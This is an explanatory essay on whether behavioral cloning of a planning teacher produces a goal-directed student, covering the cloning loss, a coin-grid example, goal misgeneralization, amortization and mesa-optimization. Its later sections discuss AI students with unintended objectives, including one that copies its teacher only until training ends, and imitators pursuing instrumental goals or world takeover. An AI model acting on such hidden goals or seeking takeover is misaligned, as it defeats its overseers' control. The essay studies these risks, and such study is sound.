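# Does behavioral cloning of a goal-directed teacher produce a goal-directed student?

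## What behavioral cloning trains, and what it means to have a goal

Behavioral cloning is a machine learning method that trains a model to copy the recorded actions of a person or another program. The records pair each situation with the action that followed it, such as a view of the road with the driver's turn of the wheel, or a chess position with the move that a strong program chose. Training adjusts the model until it predicts those actions well. Engineers then let the model act on its predictions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces the uses of this kind of imitation from autonomous driving in the 1980s to present-day robots, game-playing programs and language models.

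Many teachers copied this way have goals. A chess program searches for a win, and a pilot wants to land the plane safely. The student is trained only on the teacher's actions, not on the reasons for them. Whether the student also ends up with a goal depends partly on what the training does and partly on what "having a goal" means, and people who disagree about the answer often have different meanings in mind.

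### The loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a|s) for action *a* in situation *s*. The teacher is the system whose actions are recorded, and the student is the model that learns to copy them. The technical literature usually calls the teacher an "expert", which can mislead because the teacher need not act optimally. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) assumes that the expert acts optimally, but Foster and colleagues allow any policy. Copying uses the same calculation whether or not the teacher is optimal, though optimality matters to whether the teacher is worth copying.

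Suppose the records hold N pairs of a situation and an action. Training then looks for the student that minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This quantity is the behavioral cloning loss. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that drive among pedestrians, gives it in this form for a finite list of actions. If the student gives the teacher's action probability 1, that pair adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. If the student gives the teacher's action probability 0, the loss is infinite.

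When the teacher varies its actions in the same situation, the student with the lowest loss reproduces the variation. If the teacher blunders in 5% of its visits to some position, that student also blunders there 5% of the time, and a student that never blundered would have a higher loss. Language models use the same loss formula in their first phase of training, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

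The formula has no term for what happened next, such as whether the robot hit a pedestrian or the chess program won. *Ratatouille* describes the objectives of the task as implicit in the demonstrated behavior, and the student could learn them only from that behavior.

In the standard reinforcement learning setup, described by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the environment returns a reward, a single number, at every step. The agent learns to choose actions that make the average or discounted total reward large. To do this, it has to try different actions and work out which of them led to the reward. In cloning, the teacher has already done that work, so nobody has to write a reward function and the student never has to explore. However, Leike and colleagues note that following demonstrations typically does not produce strongly superhuman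 performance. The teacher may itself have been trained by reinforcement learning, in which case rewards shaped every action in the records, but the student still sees only the actions.

Copying can nonetheless carry a student a long way toward outcomes that it never sees. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 4R \cdot D^2$$

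Here J is a policy's average total reward, and R is the maximum total reward possible in an episode. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the student's distribution over episodes and the teacher's. If the two distributions are close, the student earns nearly as much reward as the teacher, whatever the reward function is. D² shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrated episodes, provided that the student's architecture can represent the teacher's policy.

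That is a strong guarantee of competence, and it holds without assuming that the student has a goal. But it covers only the environment that produced the demonstrations. In a new environment the inequality remains true, but nothing in training has kept D small there. The student can also do badly in the original environment, because the loss averages over situations that the teacher reached. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the student's own actions determine which situations it meets next, so a student with small errors on the teacher's path may make large ones on its own.

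An early experiment shows that a successful clone may be very simple. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times through a fixed plan, from takeoff to landing, leaving a log of about 90,000 events. A learning program turned each pilot's log into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. One takeoff rule holds the stick level if the nose points high enough, and pulls it back if the nose is too low and the plane is moving. Rules of this kind controlled the aircraft through the whole circuit more smoothly than the pilots had, apparently because the program pruned away rare and inconsistent actions.

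Bain and Sammut describe such clones as working controllers with "no representation of goals", and they report a related weakness, that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the training data. The clones also relied on hand-written code that determined which of the seven stages the flight had reached and switched to the rules for that stage, so human programmers supplied the order of the subgoals.

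### Three senses of "goal-directed"

"Goal-directed" has at least three senses here, which are predictive, internal and adaptive. The flight rules had a goal in the predictive sense, since anyone watching the plane could have predicted its path by supposing that it was trying to land. But nobody can find a goal written in the rules, so they plainly had none in the internal sense.

A system is goal-directed in the **predictive sense** to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it has a goal. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Dennett gives the example of a chess computer too complicated for anyone to predict from its program. The best hope of predicting its next move is to work out which move would be most rational for a player that wants checkmate. Dennett calls a system that can be predicted this way an intentional system, but only in relation to someone trying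 to predict it. What happens inside the system doesn't matter ("whatever its innards", as *Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988, puts it). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a numerical score for how goal-directed a system is in this sense.

This standard for having a goal may be too easy to meet. Every object, even a brick, perfectly maximizes the objective "do exactly what this object does", so the goal has to predict more than a list of the actions would. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a harder problem, using the example of a mouse that runs toward cheese. The mouse might want this particular piece or any cheese, and it might or might not still come if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. The same runs through a maze fit many goals, some more specific than others. They conclude that goal-directedness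 is not an objective property, only a measure of how well someone's model fits, and they make the same objection to attempts to infer goals from a network's internals. This is a good reason to state which alternatives an experiment rules out, but a weaker reason to give up on experiments, because any two candidate goals that imply different actions in some situation can in principle be told apart there.

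**The internal sense.** Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. By their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in very reliably because its designer searched for a design that would, but does no searching itself.

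In the **adaptive sense**, a system has a goal if it still brings about the same outcome when circumstances change, using different actions if necessary. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, compares two tic-tac-toe players. One works out the best move from the position and the rules, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The calculating player is still unbeatable, but the one using the table now loses to almost anyone. Animal psychologists have long used a similar test to separate goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenter moves the water, and if the rat soon stops running to the old spot, that counts as evidence that a goal was guiding it.

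### The coin at the end of the row

A small invented example shows how a system can have a goal in one sense but not another, and why the loss does not distinguish these senses. A player starts on the leftmost square of some row in a grid of five rows and five columns, and a coin lies on the rightmost square of the same row. The player sees the whole grid and can step up, down, left or right, and the game ends when it touches the coin. The teacher is a planner that works out the shortest route to the coin, takes one step along it, and repeats. There are no obstacles, so the shortest route from the start is always four steps to the right. The records therefore contain 20 distinct situations (five rows, four squares in each), and the action in all of them is "right".

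Now take three students:

- A table of moves, which stores the 20 situations with "right" beside each.
- A "go right" rule, which steps right whatever it sees.
- A route planner, which locates the coin on the grid and computes the shortest route to it, as the teacher does.

Each of them gives probability 1 to every action in the records, so each has a loss of zero. A million more demonstrations of the same kind would not change this. Which of them a real training run would produce depends on factors other than the loss, such as which functions the network represents most easily.

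A different student that steps into a neighboring row, walks along it and comes back at the end would still collect every coin. But it gives the teacher's first move a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. Under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 per coin, it would earn the same reward as the other students.

Next, put the player on the left end of the middle row and the coin in the top left corner, two squares straight above. The teacher goes up twice and has the coin. So does the route planner. The "go right" rule walks away from the coin and ends up against the right-hand edge. The table has no entry for this situation, and what it does depends on whatever its builder chose for missing entries. (A neural network never has a missing entry. It always outputs something, so a network that had memorized the 20 situations would have to extend them to the new one somehow.)

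A student can plan its route and still have a target other than the coin. Suppose a fourth student computes shortest routes, but always to the right-hand end of its starting row. It also has zero loss. When the coin moves, it walks to the right-hand edge, taking the same steps as the "go right" rule. Telling those two apart requires another change, such as a wall on the middle square of the row.

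| Student | Coin in its usual place | Coin in the top left corner | Wall in the row, coin in its usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | Reaches the coin | No entry | No entry |
| "Go right" rule | Reaches the coin | Walks to the right-hand edge | Stops at the wall |
| Planner aimed at the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Goes around the wall to the coin |
| Planner aimed at the end of the row | Reaches the coin | Walks to the right-hand edge | Goes around the wall to the coin |

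An agent that goes to the wrong square may still have the right goal. A planner that wants the coin but relies on an out-of-date map will also move right. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a language model navigating a grid may miss the target and still act sensibly given its mistaken beliefs about where things are. The study therefore examined the agent's behavior and also tried to decode its map and plans from the network's internal activity.

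On the 20 familiar situations, every student in the table is goal-directed in the predictive sense, because the guess "it wants the coin" predicts each move. The table of moves and the "go right" rule are goal-directed only in this sense. The planner would be goal-directed only in the internal sense if it had a faulty joystick that replaced each chosen step with a random one. It would still compare routes, but no onlooker could predict its moves from a goal, and its behavior wouldn't adjust to anything.

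The adaptive sense does not require the internal one either. A student could follow a reflex that steps up if the coin is higher, down if it is lower, and otherwise sideways toward it. That student has zero loss, compares no routes, and follows the coin anywhere on an open grid, though a wall can stop it. Commenters on the blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discuss a sturdier reflex, a maze-solver that keeps its right hand on the wall. One finds it somewhat goal-directed, although it has no apparent model of the maze, and another argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The adaptive sense is harder to find without the predictive one. If a system adjusts its actions to reach the same outcome, we can predict at least where it ends up by assuming that it wants that outcome.

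*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) requires more adaptation than this. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If the grid's controls were rewired so that "up" moved the player down, the reflex student would move away from the coin, and so would a planner that had no way to learn of the rewiring. By this standard a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater had begun to cool the room. A network that has finished reinforcement learning is generally not an agent either, since its weights no longer change. For Kenton and colleagues, the agent is the larger system that includes the process of creation, because designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat. The same holds for cloning. If someone swaps the "left"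 and "right" controls before the demonstrations and tells the teacher, the teacher chooses "left" at every step, the records change to match, and even a table of moves copied from them reaches the coin.

The coin example comes from a real experiment, though not one on cloning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. The agents had been rewarded only for getting the coin, so training based on outcomes can also leave the learned goal undetermined. More varied training reduces this ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, and the agent then went after coins anywhere.

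### Three questions about any student

Whether the student plans is a question about goals in the internal sense. A perfect match with the teacher doesn't answer it, as the table of moves and the route planner show. The evidence has to come from inside the network, or from situations where no plausible reflex would do as well as a search.

Two students can run the same algorithm but aim at different things, as the two planners do. Their behavior differs only when the coin moves. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer for a student of this kind, which searches for ways to achieve an objective that may differ from the one its designers intended. The question of what a student aims at also applies to students that do not search, since the reflex student follows the coin too.

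A comment under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests that the goal behind a lookup table lies in whatever process wrote the table, and Shah agrees that the goal that picks out the behavior need not be inside the system. The goal behind the table of moves would then be the teacher's. The answer is less clear for language models, because they learn from text by many writers who wanted different things. On one view, the model is a simulator whose goals belong to whichever character it is currently voicing.

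## The view that predicting a planner requires planning

Shortly before publishing *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Rohin Shah wrote a post on whether humans will build goal-directed agents. Shah suggested imitation as one way to avoid building them. A system that learns to behave like another agent would act in the world, and so be an agent, but Shah classed it as an agent without goals. A commenter doubted this because they could see only one way to predict what an agent with goals would do in a situation outside the training data, which was to perform the same sort of computation. The commenter considered an imitator that couldn't cope with new situations more of a tool than an agent.

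Shah agreed that a copy of a human would be goal-directed only as far as humans are, but felt that goals adopted from a person shouldn't fully count, because an assistant that switches from goal X to goal Y when the person does was never really aiming at X. A second commenter asked what would make the assistant switch. Shah had been imagining a system that keeps learning from the person, and accepted that a network trained while the person pursued X, and then given no further training, would probably go on pursuing X. Behavioral cloning usually produces a network that stops learning after training, so Shah's reply does not answer the original objection.

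The same discussion turned to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that combines a neural network with a tree search. Shah considered the whole program goal-directed because of the search. He said the network alone would still beat the person asking but was not goal-directed. The network is trained partly to copy the search's move preferences, so it is close to a clone of a planner. If the first commenter is right, a network like this can play well in unfamiliar positions only by doing something like the search internally.

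### When prediction is harder than the original task

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related argument that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text, such as the GPTs behind ChatGPT, could never need abilities that humans lack.

One of the examples uses hash functions. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and its designers try to make it impossible to recover the text from the string. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the plaintext that produced it. The page's author chose the plaintext, ran the function once, and pasted the result in front. A model that reads from left to right sees the hash first, so it can predict the plaintext only by cracking the function. If the plaintext is eight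 random lowercase letters, there are 26⁸ possibilities, or about 2 × 10¹¹. A model with no shortcut would have to try about 10¹¹ of them on average, while the author computed only one hash. If the model guesses instead, its loss is 8 × ln 26, or about 26 nats, on every plaintext.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* contrasts GPTs with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce samples that another can't distinguish from real ones. The first network could avoid this problem by choosing a plaintext and then hashing it, as the writer of the text did, but a GPT has to assign probability to the text that really came next. Similarly, people make errors without knowing in advance which ones they will make, but a model has to anticipate those errors to predict people well. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who correctly guesses someone's errors and performs them,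 which doesn't make her as error-prone as that person.

All of this concerns the task, and a model may fail at it. One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that we can infer very little about what the system will do from what the loss function would "like". Another saw no reason to think that these architectures could ever predict so well. Yudkowsky had already granted that GPTs won't factor large numbers, and he explained in the comments that he was only disputing the claim that imitation puts a ceiling on ability. I think the hash example settles that narrower point in his favor, because the loss keeps rewarding improvement well past the writer's own level.

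The hash example supports the claim that good prediction takes a lot of problem-solving, but it weakens the commenter's claim under Shah's post that the student has to solve the problem in the teacher's way. A model that cracked hashes would be doing something its teacher never did. Yudkowsky himself concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

### The argument in premises

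Write Q(s, a) for the value that the teacher assigns to action *a* in situation *s*. For the planner that walks to a coin, this could be minus the number of steps needed to reach the coin if it starts with *a*. The argument then runs:

1. In each situation *s*, the teacher takes the action with the highest value, argmax_a Q(s, a).
2. Situations come from some distribution D, and on a fraction 1−ε of them the student's top choice is the teacher's action.
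3. Whoever names the teacher's action in *s* has solved the teacher's decision problem in *s*, however they found the answer.
4. So the student solves that problem on a fraction 1−ε of D.
5. Any algorithm that does so needs some minimum amount of computation, which is the problem's average-case difficulty on D at error rate ε. The student's computation must meet that minimum.

The student has to predict the teacher's choice rather than find the best action. If the teacher is a chess program that looks 12 moves ahead, the student has to find the move that this search would pick, even when that move is bad.

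A low loss establishes the second premise. Whenever the student's top choice differs from the teacher's action, the student gave that action a probability of at most one half, so the loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss on fresh situations is L, then ε is at most L/0.69. With a loss of 0.05, the student's top choice is wrong at most about 7% of the time.

The fourth step describes what computer scientists call a heuristic algorithm. Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic algorithm with error probability δ as one that fails on at most a fraction δ of a given distribution. Errorless heuristics report failure instead of giving a wrong answer. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) defines these alongside heuristics with two-sided error, which can be wrong without warning. A cloned network normally has two-sided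 error, since it always outputs some action.

The fifth premise needs care because theorists usually measure difficulty by how the work grows as problems get larger, while a trained network has a fixed size and handles inputs up to a fixed length. Its weights may also store answers computed during training. The relevant minimum is therefore the least work needed by a program that stores as much information as the student does, and for most planning problems nobody knows what that minimum is.

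Even if predicting a planner took a lot of computation, that would not show which method the student uses. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to copy shortest routes that an ordinary software library had found through graphs of up to 10 points. After about a million examples, a two-layer network found a shortest route 99.42% of the time on new graphs. The team found no evidence of the usual step-by-step algorithms inside it. The network's first layer represents each connection in the graph as a point in an abstract space, where distances roughly track distances in the graph. The second layer attends to the connections that touch the current point or the target, and the network picks the next step that appears to leave the shortest remaining distance. When the team wrote this procedure as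 a separate program, it scored 99.32%.

So this student copies a planner almost perfectly but never looks more than one step ahead. It does compare possible steps by how close they seem to bring it to the target, so someone with a broad definition of search could still call it an optimizer.

### Table or planner: the compression version

Another version of the argument is that a student is too small to store an answer for every situation. It therefore needs a shorter procedure, and the shortest procedure that reproduces a planner's choices may be a planner.

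A player and a coin can occupy different squares of a 10-by-10 grid in 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways. If a wall may or may not stand at each of 20 places between neighboring squares, there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements of walls, a little over a million. A complete table of moves therefore needs about 9,900 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁰.

A route planner for the same grid takes a few lines of code. It writes 0 on the coin's square, 1 on every square one step away, 2 on the squares one step beyond those, and so on. Then it moves the player to a neighboring square with a lower number. This takes at most about 400 checks, since there are 100 squares with up to four neighbors each. Adding another 20 possible walls would make the table about a million times larger, but the planner's code would stay the same.

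At two bits per move, the original table would take up about 2.6 gigabytes, less than the weights of many language models, so storage alone doesn't rule out a student that memorizes the table. But a million different demonstrations would fill only about one entry in 10,000, so a student that merely stored them would have no move for nearly every new situation. If the student still gets 95% of new situations right, it must have learned something more general than a table.

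But a program can be more general than a table without planning. The reflex that steps toward the coin is shorter than the planner, and only walls can make it wrong. Suppose that it disagrees with the teacher in 2% of situations and that the planner's code is 3,000 bits longer. We could correct the reflex by listing the exceptions, which would take about 0.17 bits per demonstration (0.14 to mark which ones are exceptions and 0.03 to give the right moves). The list would take 17 bits for 100 demonstrations, far less than the planner's extra code, but about 170,000 bits for a million. After roughly 17,000 demonstrations, the planner becomes a shorter description than the reflex plus its list of exceptions.

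Those figures compare only a planner and a reflex with a list of exceptions. A network could instead learn a few rules about common wall patterns, which might be simpler than either. A procedure that is short in computer code may also be hard for a network to implement, because code can repeat a loop any number of times, while a network needs layers to carry out each repetition.

Some defenders point to the brain as evidence that training on prediction can produce something much richer than a set of associations. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws on predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensation. Even if the theory is right, brains are weak evidence about what prediction would build by itself, because evolution also shaped them and they learn from rewards.

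### Amortization

Perhaps the most direct challenge to this view comes from amortization, which means doing heavy computation during training so that a learned function can later produce answers quickly. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts this with direct optimization, in which a system works out a good response at run time, as a tree search does. An amortized system learns a mapping from problems to solutions, and it handles a new problem by generalizing from old solutions instead of searching for a new one. Behavioral cloning is amortization in this sense, with the teacher's actions as the solutions.

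Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, compared a learned policy for a simulated humanoid robot with an optimizer that computed each action from scratch. The policy handled a batch of 1,000 states in 0.65 milliseconds, about 1,000 times faster than the optimizer. It had been trained to maximize an estimate of future reward, not to clone a teacher, but both methods produce a network that chooses an action in a single pass. Amos calls such a model fully amortized because it predicts the solution without using the objective.

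A policy that runs 1,000 times faster than the optimizer cannot be running the same optimizer. If "the same sort of computation" means the same optimizer, the commenter under Shah's post was wrong. Defenders of the view can answer that some of the work was done in training and its results are stored in the weights, which the minimum in the fifth premise already takes into account. The optimizer may also have been an inefficient way to solve this family of problems, in which case the minimum was already low.

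They can also point to the limits of amortization. Amos warns that it does not solve otherwise intractable problems, that it works best on a narrow range of problems, and that it is typically less accurate than standard algorithms. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) compared policies that choose an action in one step with policies that refine their choice over several steps. The one-step policies were close to optimal, but in some cases they missed the best action, which the iterative policies found. A student that has to match its teacher on close decisions, over a wide range of problems, may need to do some of the optimizing itself.

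Millidge accepts that training an amortized system could produce a direct optimizer inside it, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem directly. One commenter argues that language models probably already contain something close to search, because they imitate goal-pursuing humans so well. Another replies that, with so much training, the models could have learned heuristics that lead to the same behavior without search. Both commenters would expect the models to imitate familiar behavior well, so good imitation can't show which of them is right.

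Unfamiliar problems are more informative. Millidge notes that a tree search with enough computing power can produce behavior unlike anything it has done before, while an amortized system depends on how well its learned function generalizes. If a student still matches a planner far outside its training data, amortization becomes a less likely explanation.

### Limited depth

Millidge doubts that current networks can contain a powerful optimizer, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does. Yudkowsky uses the same limit when he says GPT-4 must predict, in "200 serial steps" or so, text that people spent hours writing.

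How much this matters depends on the problem. On an open 10-by-10 grid, opposite corners are 18 steps apart, and walls can make the shortest route longer. A network that copied the route planner literally, with one round of numbering per layer, would need at least 18 layers. A faster method starts with the distances between all pairs of squares up to two steps apart, then joins routes at their midpoints to get the distances up to four steps, then eight, and so on. Seven doublings cover any route on 100 squares. Each doubling takes about a million additions, but they can all run at the same time, which suits a neural network. Cohen and colleagues found an even shallower solution for their small graphs, where two layers were enough but one was not.

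Games like chess are harder to fit into a single pass, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move and nobody knows a comparable trick. Defenders reply that a student with too few layers to solve the teacher's problem will not match the teacher either, so its error rate ε goes up and the argument no longer implies much about it. Language models also have a partial way around the limit, since each token they write becomes input to the next pass. Millidge suggests that an optimizer could form across many passes even if none fits within one.

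### Easy choices and partial heuristics

A high rate of agreement with the teacher may be weak evidence of planning if most of the teacher's choices are obvious. Suppose a share *h* of decisions are hard and a simple rule gets all the others right. A student with error rate ε must then get at least 1 − ε/h of the hard decisions right. If 5% of decisions are hard and the student errs on 4% of all decisions, it needs to get only 20% of the hard ones right, and random guessing among four actions would get 25% right. A student could therefore agree with a planner 96% of the time without having learned anything about the decisions that require planning. At an error rate of 1%, it would have to get 80% of the hard decisions right.

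*Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) credits the computer scientist Leonid Levin with the observation that many problems which are very hard in the worst case may be easy on most inputs, or on most of the inputs that matter in practice. A student could therefore do well with a collection of heuristics that each cover one common type of situation.

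Defenders can reply that heuristics have limits too. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reviews theoretical results on how well heuristics can do on hard problems. But such results don't rule out a student that fails on a fixed share of situations, and cloned students are usually allowed to. A more useful reply is to propose measuring agreement on the hard decisions alone, so that high agreement on easy ones doesn't mask failures. Training also favors improvement on the hard decisions, because a student that guesses among four actions on the hard 5% still has an average loss of 0.07 and can reduce it only by doing better there, though it may not succeed.

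The strongest theorem on the defenders' side concerns students that handle many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that receives a goal as part of its input, such as "reach this state, then that one". Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible. They proved that anyone who can query the policy can then work out how the environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the recovered estimate of P is at most

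$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from offering the policy a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first action shows which goal it has the better chance of achieving, and a series of such choices narrows down P. With 51 stages, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability, so the policy may have learned nothing about that event. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result and shows that it holds for less general agents, since the proof needs only goals built from two different subgoals.

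This is a serious problem for the idea that a broadly competent student could be a loose collection of tricks with no information about how its world works. But the theorem does not apply to many clones. A student that only walks to coins has single-stage goals, for which the bound is uninformative, and Richens and colleagues proved that no world model can be recovered from a policy that is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action. The theorem also covers every policy that performs well enough, including a huge table of moves. Such a table would contain a world model in the sense that someone could reconstruct one from its entries, even though choosing a move from the table never involves using a model.

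### The form that survives

A student need not repeat its teacher's computation, as the route-finding transformers and the amortized robot policy show in different ways. But if a student matches a planner in new situations drawn from a range too wide to memorize, including on decisions that simple rules get wrong, then it has some general way of solving the planner's problem across that range. Its stored knowledge and its computation must together be enough to solve it.

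The commenter under Shah's post was concerned with situations outside the training data, where the argument depends on the student still choosing the teacher's actions. A student that does so after circumstances change is almost by definition goal-directed in the adaptive sense. But low training loss doesn't guarantee that a student will do this, as the example of the planner aimed at the end of the row showed.

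Even if this weaker claim is true, a successful student may or may not search, so some researchers have looked inside chess networks trained on the output of a search program.

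## The view that the student acquires an objective of its own

A student that plans has to plan toward something, and the cloning loss does not specify what. Hubinger and colleagues worked out a general account of how a network could end up with an objective that nobody chose for it. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and the quantity it improves the base objective. In cloning, the base objective is the match between the student's predictions and the teacher's actions. If the trained network itself searches through plans, the standard by which it ranks them is its mesa-objective. Assuming that the network finds the best policy by its own standard, the two objectives are related like this:

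$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Training compares policies, so the mesa-objective affects the loss only through the policy it produces. This is why the planner aimed at the coin and the one aimed at the end of the row could both reach zero loss.

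A cloned planner could have the wrong objective in several ways. It might pursue a slightly distorted version of the teacher's goal. It might pursue accurate prediction and work out the teacher's next action as a means to that. Or it might pursue an unrelated goal and copy the teacher only until training ends. The arguments for each possibility are different, as are the replies.

### Why training might favor search

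Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off in varied environments. In their toy model, the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning the network's response to each situation, or on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs. If the search costs f(x) bits to build, each situation gets a total of

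$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits to build. If there are 10 kinds of situation, using those 100 bits for tuning instead would give 10 bits in each, so tuning is better. With 10,000 kinds, tuning would give only 0.01 bits in each, so search is much better.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. The small transformers that copied shortest routes learned one shallow procedure that worked for nearly every graph, so variety alone did not force them to look far ahead. Hubinger and colleagues also describe pressures against search. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that helps only once most of it is in place. A penalty on running time favors heuristics worked out in advance. If a network plans anyway, the same penalty favors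 a mesa-objective that is quick to compute and usually agrees with the real one. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a dislike of pain and a taste for food, so people don't have to calculate how each act will affect the spread of their genes.

The paper's examples of mismatched objectives mostly concern reinforcement learning, which Hubinger and colleagues say is their main focus. In one, an agent earns reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red, and it may learn to seek red things instead. In another, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an agent rewarded for the light may come to value button presses. Hubinger and colleagues think mesa-optimizers could also appear in other kinds of training, and they come closest to discussing imitation in a short passage on modeling people. They suggest that predicting human behavior might require a process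 similar to human judgment, "complete with internal motives", and that a system that can reason about optimizers could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize.

Cloning has the same red-door problem, as the coin example showed. The lamp problem is worse under cloning, because a rewarded agent could in principle work out from the ten-second delay that the lamp is what matters, while a cloned student sees only the button presses. But cloning penalizes any odd goal that changes the student's steps, even if the outcome stays the same, as it did with the detour through a neighboring row.

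### Krueger's argument about imitation

The machine learning researcher David Krueger applied this concern directly to cloning in a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). The argument has three steps:

1. If we train a flexible model that favors simple explanations to imitate human decisions, it should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which involves planning.
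2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. Imitation might therefore produce an AI that plans toward the wrong ends. Such an AI would probably have instrumental goals, meaning subgoals such as acquiring resources that help with almost any final goal, and could be dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period, or whose utility (the value they place on outcomes) has an upper limit. The AI might infer the same planning process without the limit.

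Two invented examples show how much this could matter. Suppose a person who looks 30 days ahead can take one job that pays 1 unit a day, or a second that pays nothing for 40 days and then 3 units a day. Over 30 days, the first job pays 30 units and the second pays nothing. Over a year, they pay 365 and 975. A student that has learned the person's planning but not the 30-day limit takes the second job. Or suppose a person has no use for more than 10 coins, and so prefers 10 for certain to an even chance of 1,000. A student that values every coin equally takes the gamble, because its expected value is 500 coins.

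The limit makes no difference in most everyday choices, so it may rarely show up in the records. Suppose it matters in one record in 100, and a student that leaves it out gives the teacher's actual choice a probability of 1% in those cases. The mistake then adds about 0.046 to the average loss, which gives training a clear signal to correct it. If the limit matters in only one record in a million, the mistake adds less than 0.000005. Leaving out the limit also makes the program shorter, so a preference for simple explanations favors the mistake until the data contradict it.

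*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* lists three caveats. The human teacher may know things about the context that the model doesn't have access to, and without that information the model may learn a very different solution. If the imitation is close enough, its mistakes may be fairly harmless. Developers could also choose a type of model that can't represent planning, although it would be somewhat less competent wherever copying the teacher requires planning. Krueger is quite uncertain about how important the issue is.

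### The case that imitating humans is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept everyone's death. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell from a real human. Training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts that it would behave this way needs a careful argument for every step.

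They then answer six arguments to the contrary, including Krueger's. As they present it, "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". Optimality is the simplest explanation of some of the human actions the imitator has seen, so it would act optimally in similar contexts, and the optimal way to accomplish almost anything involves taking over the world first.

Cohen and Hutter make two objections. The first is that no human action looks optimal in the sense that includes taking over the world as a precaution. People may agonize for hours over the wording of a paper, but that is far from taking over the world to get the wording right. The second is that an imitator has to explain its whole dataset, and a model in which people act normally in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few special ones would be a strange and cumbersome explanation.

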